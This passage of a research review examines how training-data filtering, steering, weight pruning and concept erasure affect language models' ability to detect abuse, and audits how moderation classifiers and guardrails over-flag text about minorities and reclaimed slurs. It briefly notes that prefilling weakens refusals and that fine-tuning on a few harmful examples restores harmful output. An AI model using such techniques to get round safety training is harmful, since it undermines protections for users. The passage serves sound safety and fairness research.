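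Training was too expensive to repeat many times, so differences of under one per cent could be due to chance. The results for generation are partly circular, because the same classifier filtered the data and judged the output. The models learned to identify toxicity from labelled examples, so the experiment does not show how a filtered model would do if a developer instead described the moderation rules in a prompt, though Longpre and colleagues expect similar results.

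They recommend that developers who care about identifying toxicity keep toxic text in the training data and reduce toxic output later by other means.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes that later step easier. Their hypothesis starts from the fact that a model has to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so some features must share directions. They define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

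Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, each of length one. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and medical language has (0.8, 0.6). Their entanglement is 0.8, so moving a vector 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 4 units away from medical language. If medical language had the direction (0, 1), the same edit would not affect the vector's medical-language component. Li and colleagues suspected that a model that rarely encounters toxic text represents toxicity with directions it already uses for more common features.

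The first experiment used a tiny model with four-entry vectors and 12 artificial features. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement, bringing it closer to the average for the other features.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step. Keeping C4 constant avoids a weakness of filtering experiments, because no model lost any clean text.

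Models trained on more 4chan data were consistently better at detecting toxic text in ToxiGen, a dataset of text about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. A moderate amount of 4chan data also improved general knowledge. The researchers then trained probes on the output of each attention head, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none, and more heads had very accurate probes. Garg's objection to probing is weaker here, because both models were given the same texts, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference. However, the difference is small, and higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of lower entanglement.

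The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity during text generation by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads along the probes' directions. Toxicity scores in the table range from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
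|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, unsteered | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, unsteered | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen prompts, with almost the same damage to ordinary text. This advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model with strong steering was slightly less toxic than the 4chan model with medium steering, with about the same damage to ordinary text.

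Steering reduced toxicity most at about 10% 4chan data. Beyond that, steered models became more toxic, although they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. The researchers say developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment. Detection, unlike steering, kept improving as the share of 4chan posts increased.

The pattern was similar for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer some answers over others. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 with no 4chan data, 27.5 with 10% and 29.3 with 20%. Adding 4chan data helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, where toxicity fell only from 39.3 with none to 37.6 with 10%.

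Both experiments support the claim that exposure to abuse helps a model recognise it. But both used models far smaller than those companies deploy in late 2026, and a larger model trained on much more text might learn enough about abuse to recognise it even after strict filtering.

### Disabling harmful answers without removing the knowledge

If a model used the same internal machinery to write abuse and to recognise it, a developer could not remove one ability without harming the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that the two can come apart. They looked for weights that help a model answer harmful requests, such as requests for malware or hate speech. For each weight W, they calculated

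I = W × (slope of the loss on a harmful answer with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. A strongly negative I means setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative values of I to zero, except those also important for harmless tasks. This removed at most one weight in 100,000. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

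They then tested whether the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. In every row except the last, they made refusal harder by prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer for it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
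| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to judge a request, no prefilling | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that detection and explanation stayed largely intact. This is fair for harmful requests, most of which the models still recognised, but the models kept this knowledge better than the ability to use it. Llama also flagged about a third of harmless requests, which would make it a poor moderator, and Qwen usually refused to judge requests at all unless the researchers wrote the start of its answer.

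In Qwen, the researchers could also do the reverse, removing detection while leaving most other abilities in place. In Llama, detection declined together with general knowledge and coherence. The evidence that generation can be separated from detection is therefore clearer than the evidence that detection can be separated from everything else the model knows.

This doesn't contradict the filtering experiments, because the pruned models had already learned about harm, and fine-tuning them on 30 harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers. But the study challenges the assumption that a developer must accept worse detection to get less harmful output. A developer could let the model learn about abuse and then disable the part that produces it. This may work only after safety training, because the researchers could separate harmful answers from general abilities much more cleanly in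 safety-trained models.

### Teaching a model to refuse in a domain it never learned

Another argument against filtering is that developers can't control how a model behaves on a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find medical words and phrases and replaced each token with a placeholder, rather than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored close to chance on two medical exams.

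They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The result depended heavily on the filtering method. A model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

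Rathi and Radford offer a plausible explanation for the apparent conflict between this success and the findings on toxicity. A model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, but toxic text mostly combines familiar words in hostile ways, so unfamiliarity is little help in detecting it. In a further test that supports this explanation, probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on unfiltered ones, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

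Moderation requires telling harmful messages from harmless ones on the same subject. If a developer removed every mention of gay people from the training data, the model might learn to refuse all questions about them. It would probably still struggle to tell a message that mocks a gay teenager from one that offers support, because both would contain the same unfamiliar words. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but the medical results suggest that a filtered model could moderate badly even if it were easy to control.

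### From toxicity to identity

A toxicity filter removes some harmless writing about minorities but leaves a lot of text about them in the training data. A model trained on filtered data can still learn what Islam is from encyclopedias and news reports. Its lower scores on toxicity detection tests could come from a poorer grasp of insults, slurs and hostile tone, with its concepts of the targeted groups unchanged. The filtering experiments therefore can't establish that erasing a model's concepts of religion or sexuality would make it worse at detecting abuse.

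Some abuse, such as a threat to kill someone, is also easy to detect without any concept of the target's identity. But to recognise a sarcastic offer of bacon to a Muslim neighbour as abuse, a reader has to know both that the neighbour is Muslim and that many Muslims don't eat pork. Removing an identity concept should therefore mainly make implied abuse harder to detect.

The work on entanglement may carry over better, since the tiny-model experiment concerned rare features in general. If a group rarely appears in the training data, the model may give it a direction that overlaps with other concepts. A developer who filtered out text about a small religious minority and later tried to neutralise the remaining signal could then do more damage than one who had left the text in. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

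The pruning results probably carry over less well to concepts of groups. When Orgad and colleagues used trivia questions to try to remove the weights behind factual knowledge, the model's other abilities declined roughly in proportion. Knowing what Ramadan is seems closer to knowing a fact than to a habit of answering harmful requests, so pruning a group's concept may cause much wider damage than disabling the model's harmful answers.

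### Direct tests on identity

Few experiments have removed identity information and then measured how well a system detects abuse. The closest is in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023), which introduced KRaM. KRaM trains a neural network to push apart the vectors of texts that share an attribute, while keeping the overall spread of the vectors about the same. Distances between vectors then no longer reveal the attribute.

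The researchers used the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, in which each comment has scores for the groups it mentions. They selected comments that mentioned at least one religion, obtained a vector for each comment from GPT-3.5, and erased religion from the vectors. Accuracy at classifying comments as toxic fell from 93.2% to 92.1%. In a separate test, they erased labels for gender and sexual orientation, including "homosexual, gay, or lesbian" and "transgender", and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.1%.

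These small losses count against the strongest form of the claim, that a system without identity information can't detect abuse. But overall accuracy could hide a serious failure. The religion test set had about 18,000 comments, so a fall of 1.1 points means roughly 200 more mistakes. If 1% of the comments were abusive in a way that only someone who knew the target's religion could recognise, a classifier that missed all of them would lose only one point. If most comments were harmless, a classifier could also miss much of the abuse and still have high accuracy, the same problem as with CelebA's rare "Chubby" label.

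The researchers erased religion from each comment's vector only after GPT-3.5 had processed the comment with its full knowledge of religion. The vector could therefore already have encoded that the comment was hostile, and the classifier could use that signal without information about which religion was attacked. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can hide religion from the last step of a moderation system with little loss of performance, but much weaker evidence about a model that lacked the concept while processing the comments. The erasure was also probably incomplete, since later tests with stronger probes recovered other attributes after KRaM.

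Annotators often label harmless tweets in African-American English as abusive, and classifiers learn the same mistake. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to make a classifier's vectors less informative about the writer's dialect. On a dataset of 100,000 tweets, the share of harmless African-American English tweets labelled offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%.

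The method failed on a second dataset, where the same kind of error rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. In that test set, annotators had labelled 97% of the African-American English tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to measure. When the researchers extended the adversarial training, accuracy at detecting abuse dropped drastically. They conclude that dialect cannot be removed completely without making detection worse. Part of that loss may be harmless or even welcome, though, because the labels from a classifier that stops penalising dialect will differ from those of annotators who did penalise it.

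This experiment supports stopping the classifier from inferring the writer's race, since a moderator seldom needs to know it to judge a message. The classifier may still need the concept of race when a message attacks Black people, so the experiment doesn't support removing that concept.

*Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) comes closer to testing the target's identity, because the researchers trained a classifier on posts in which they had masked the names of targeted communities. Accuracy rose slightly and bias fell, probably because the classifier could no longer treat a group's name as a sign of hate. The researchers accept that masking also loses information. "Getting rid of", for example, is innocent when the object is rubbish and hateful when it is a community, and the mask hides which community the writer meant. The underlying model, BERT, had already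 learned about these communities from other text, so the experiment changed how the classifier used their names but did not remove the concepts from the model.

Two other studies offer less direct evidence. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) reports hate-speech detection before and after an automatic tool removed personal details from posts. Detection changed little on two sets of Reddit posts, where the F1 score rose from 89.0 to 90.0 and from 86.0 to 86.8, but worsened on a set of tweets, where it fell from 91.0 to 87.2. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) compared removing hate speech against socially dominant groups from the training examples with removing hate speech against other groups. Removing the examples about dominant groups significantly improved detection in only two of seven datasets, which the researchers do not consider convincing evidence that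 such examples hinder detection.

None of these experiments tests body size, so they don't show whether a system without a concept of fatness would miss abuse of fat people. The Jigsaw labels that KRaM erased cover religion, gender and sexual orientation. Much of the abuse of fat people may be hard to recognise without the concept, because words such as "whale" and "pig" are harmless in most other contexts.

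A better test would remove one group's concept from every layer of a moderation model as it processes text, perhaps by adapting affine concept editing, and use new probes to confirm the removal. It would then score the model separately on explicit abuse of that group, implied abuse and harmless mentions, and repeat the test for a group whose concept was still in place. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) provides a useful example for part of this test, since it checks classifiers on both hateful posts and *New York Times* articles that contain no hate speech. If detection fell only for implied abuse of the erased group, that would be strong evidence for keeping the concept. A similar fall for both groups would suggest that the edit had damaged the model more generally.

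## Audits of moderation filters and safety classifiers

In an audit, researchers give text to a filter or classifier that developers already use and check its decisions, so they don't need to train a model of their own. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found that such systems flag harmless text because it mentions a minority.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) traced this error to the training data, in which the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

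Suppose 9.6% of 100,000 comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set. Then 500 comments would contain the word "gay", including 288 of the 9,600 toxic ones. A comment with the word would be toxic 58% of the time, six times the average rate. A classifier can do fairly well on such data by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity, and the data contain too few harmless uses for it to learn otherwise.

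Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst affected words. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" or "I am a" followed by an identity word. For each word t, they compared its false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags) with the rate for all words together, and added up the differences:

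Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Adding harmless examples of identity words reduced the false positive measure by 29%. The same measure for toxic sentences that the classifier missed fell by 16%, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding 4,620 random passages instead made the false positive measure slightly worse, so the improvement came from the harmless examples. Perspective's developers used the same remedy in a later version of their toxicity model. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), this reduced the bias around words such as "gay" and "lesbian" but did not eliminate it.

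Another remedy is to mask identity words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" not toxic. One method in the paper, called blindness, replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, so the two sentences must get the same score. But if the placeholder is more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, the classifier might still learn to rate any sentence that mentions a group as more toxic. Masking did reduce bias in the HateXplain experiment described earlier, but it also hid which community a post was about. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes a third remedy, which leaves the word in place but penalises the classifier during training for giving it too much importance.

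False alarms matter more when most of the text is clean. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective API to score text from several language models. For a standard model, 4.1% of the flagged texts contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its texts. For a model trained on strictly filtered data, the share among flagged texts was 30.2%, probably because filtering had removed much of the real toxicity, so false alarms made up more of the flagged texts. One researcher checked 50 texts and judged 16 to be false alarms, 17 toxic and 17 unclear, which gives only a rough estimate of how common false alarms were.

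### Dialect and word lists

In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported a similar error for dialect. Classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. The error came from the annotators' labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov instead tried to solve the problem by hiding dialect from the classifier, with mixed results.

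Word lists make cruder mistakes because they ignore context. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, whose makers had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. The filter also removed harmless writing by and about sexual minorities, and text in African-American English much more often than text in White-aligned English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer systems have the same fault.

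### Four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the sentences for words about gender and regional origin, and looked up the gender and birthplace of named people in Wikidata, a public database. Then they ran seven systems on the sentences. Four were pretraining filters: the slur list Hatebase, the Shutterstock list of sexual words used for C4, and two trained classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The other three were guardrails, language models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged.

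| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Filter, word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | Filter, word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | Filter, classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Filter, classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
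| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Shutterstock and the three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama-Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The guardrails come from different developers, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China, so the pattern is probably not due to one company's policy.

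Of the other three filters, Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because its list lacks the relevant slurs, and Dolma and HateBERT flagged the two at almost the same rate. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but these results do not support that claim for transgender people.

The percentages also don't show how often these systems flag ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the gap between the groups could be larger or smaller in an ordinary collection of web pages. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail called only 1.5% to 4.2% unsafe. The description of the sample doesn't quite fit the numbers, however. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence, the four filters' rates would add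 up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.

The rates for Central America look especially odd. In the table, 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from a list of sexual terms, which cannot be typical of writing about Guatemala or Panama. A few pornographic sites repeating the same advertisement could produce this figure, and the paper's confidence intervals would not reflect this because they are calculated as if every sentence were independent. The identity word lists may also have matched irrelevant sentences. A search for "questioning" as a gender identity could pick up a sentence about the police questioning a witness, although the researchers say they dropped ambiguous terms.

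Sexual content could also explain part of the gap for transgender people. Pornographic sites often use words for transgender people as labels, and a guardrail that flags such a page may have classified it correctly. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed much more with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters. Their Cohen's kappa with the list was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could mean that the guardrails react to individual sexual words, or that they and the list both detect sexual content.

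To see whether the flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of what guardrails flagged. One sentence, which Dolma had flagged, described how doctors examine a wart. Another praised a lesbian character and a drag queen who seemed to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera.

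The percentages are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figures do not apply to flagged text in general. The students also judged each sentence in isolation, so a harmless sentence from a pornographic page would look harmless. They agreed with each other 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Their reasons sometimes conflicted. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads objectified the workers, and marked others to be kept because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

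A bigger problem is that the paper gives the 88.5% and 91.3% only for the whole sample. The two students thought most flags were unnecessary, but the results do not show that flags on transgender mentions were wrong more often than flags on cisgender ones. The audit is therefore good evidence that some systems flag transgender mentions more often, but much weaker evidence that they do so by mistake.

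### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for one another with affection or pride. Linguists call this reclaiming the word, and it makes moderation difficult because the same post could be friendly from one person and abusive from another.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult aimed at women). They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities through networks of AI researchers. The annotators judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author belonged to the group the word targets. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post, first under the same assumption and then assuming that the author was an outsider.

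The table compares these answers with scores from Perspective API. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The last two columns give the average distance between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Annotators' agreement on whether the use is reclaimed | Perspective's distance, author in the group | Perspective's distance, author an outsider |
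|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to the share of annotators who would report a post by an outsider (0.14 away on average) but far too high for the same post by a Black author (0.42 away). Changing only the supposed author therefore moved that share by at least 28 percentage points on average, the difference between the two gaps. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both cases the same score, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

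Some of Perspective's mistakes had nothing to do with the author. It gave a high toxicity score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the writer used the British slang word for them. A reader can tell that the post is harmless without knowing the writer's sexuality.

Platforms are now replacing Perspective API with language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight of these models on the 300 posts, with Perspective API as a baseline. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). For each post, they treated the annotators' majority view of whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory as the correct answer.

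About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than labelling every post as reclaimed would have been, and only with definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and had the lowest accuracy, 37%. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones. The systems performed best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the annotators slightly less than chance would predict. Llama 3 had the highest kappa on the n-word, 0.04.

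Chance and Chang suggest that these systems understand Black users' language least well. That may be true, but the annotators' agreement follows the same order, highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. They agreed no more than chance would predict on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, and no system can reliably match labels that the annotators could not agree on. The comparison with Perspective API is better evidence of a problem for Black users, because it uses the share of annotators who would report a post and does not need a single correct answer.

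The basic prompt also put the models at a disadvantage because it did not tell them to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. A second prompt added this assumption and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Results improved for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. Because the second prompt made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show which one helped. The models' explanations also began to repeat the prompt's vocabulary, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion".

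For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a system would score by calling every post reclaimed. The statement mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient towards reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. The probability it gave to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and for the n-word the two falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be adjusted through the prompt.

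Most of these models are at least about two years old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The audits also leave out body size. Dixon and colleagues' charts cover 50 identity words, none about weight, and Stranisci and colleagues looked only at gender and region. "Fat" would be a useful word to test because some activists have reclaimed it, many people use it as an insult, and it has an ordinary descriptive meaning.

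### What queer participants counted as harm

Counting wrong decisions does not show which matter most to the people affected. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) put that question to 16 queer attendees of a workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. In groups of four, participants spent 30 minutes listing the harms that one kind of system might cause.

One group considered a model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They objected that such models flag drag performers and transgender creators regardless of context. They also listed harms that error rates would not measure: creators start to censor themselves, young queer people lose places where they can find others like them, and people whose income depends on their posts cannot find out why a post was removed or challenge the decision. The group thought the most important choice was how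 to define "sexually explicit", which was made before any training.

Another group argued that people who label moderation data may mark a drag performance as harmful if they are unfamiliar with queer culture, and that labels should have several dimensions instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". A third group, which looked at chatbots funded by advertising, worried that companies might use what people disclose about their identity to target them. Participants across the workshop wanted systems to understand queer expression without companies exploiting information about individual queer people.

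The paper recommends that developers "recognize identity throughout the pipeline", which in practice means checking who the annotators are and writing down the assumptions about identity at each stage. The recommendation does not address a model's internal vectors. The participants discussed types of system and did not test any product, earlier research had already described nearly all the harms, and the worksheets may have led the groups towards similar answers. The workshop is therefore evidence of what some queer people with technical backgrounds count as harm, but not of how often that harm happens.

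### Weaker identity signals or richer ones

These errors may need different fixes. A developer could weaken the identity signal that a classifier misuses when it flags "Some people are gay". But a classifier that cannot distinguish abusive from reclaimed uses of a slur needs more information about who is speaking and about whom, so weakening the signal could make it worse.

Over-flagging alone does not show which remedy is better. Masking identity words can reduce it, but Dixon and colleagues also reduced it by leaving the word "gay" in place and giving the classifier more harmless text about gay people. Their classifier improved by learning more about how people use the word. The filter audit does not settle this either, because it compares different sentences about different groups, and those sentences may differ in much more than the group they mention.

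More informative tests change one thing at a time. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues compared two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The right answer is the same for both, so any difference in the score is a misuse of the identity word. When Chance and colleagues' annotators kept the whole post and changed only its author, the right answer often changed. Sap and colleagues' annotators became more lenient once they knew a tweet's dialect. These last two findings support giving a moderation system more information, and are examples of the difference awareness discussed earlier. They are compatible with the first test, because a system can ignore the mere mention of a group and still take account of who is speaking to whom.

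But a moderator needs an attribution about the author, not just a concept of the group. Guessing the author's ethnicity or sexuality from dialect or earlier posts would carry the same risks of error and exposure as monitoring. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. A platform could instead let users say how they want it to treat such words, use the rest of the conversation as context, or send these posts to human reviewers. None of these requires the model to infer anyone's ethnicity or sexuality, but the first two would work better if the model had a good concept of the group and of how its members use the word.

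### What decisions cannot show about representations

An audit of a system's decisions cannot show what the system represents. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its vectors might still separate reclaimed posts from derogatory ones, with the final layers flagging any text that contains a slur. In that case, retraining the final layers might be enough. If the vectors do not encode the difference, the developer would need different training data. A probe could help distinguish these cases, but 300 posts with such disputed labels would be poor training data for it.

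Audits reveal a little more when they measure confidence as well as decisions. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that some matched the labels of annotators from minority groups accurately but with low confidence. A moderator who looked only at accuracy would miss this. Confidence is still an output, though, so it doesn't directly show what a model represents internally.

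Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, did look inside a toxicity classifier. Its developers had trained it to predict which groups a comment mentioned as well as whether the comment was toxic, and it did well on fairness tests that looked only at its outputs. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Muslims are" followed by adjectives that ranged from very negative to very positive, and averaged the classifier's vectors for sets of 50 sentences. Then they checked whether a tiny step along that average vector would raise the toxicity score of 1,000 random tweets. The result is the share of tweets for which it would:

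score = (number of tweets x with ∇h(x) · v > 0) / (number of tweets)

Here v is the average vector, and ∇h(x) is the direction in which the toxicity score of tweet x rises fastest.

When the sentences began with "They are", the score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives and 0 for neutral and positive ones, as it should be. For sentences about gay people, Muslims and Black people, it stayed high even with very positive adjectives. Adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text would make this classifier rate it as more toxic. The classifier made the opposite error for sentences about disabled people, where even very negative adjectives had no significant effect.

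The test used only one sentence pattern, and a small step along an average vector differs from a real change to a comment. But the result suggests one classifier can make both kinds of mistake. Training it to recognise identity groups had not stopped it from treating some of them as a sign of abuse. Reducing the weight of identity words might correct that, but it would not teach the classifier to recognise hostility towards disabled people.
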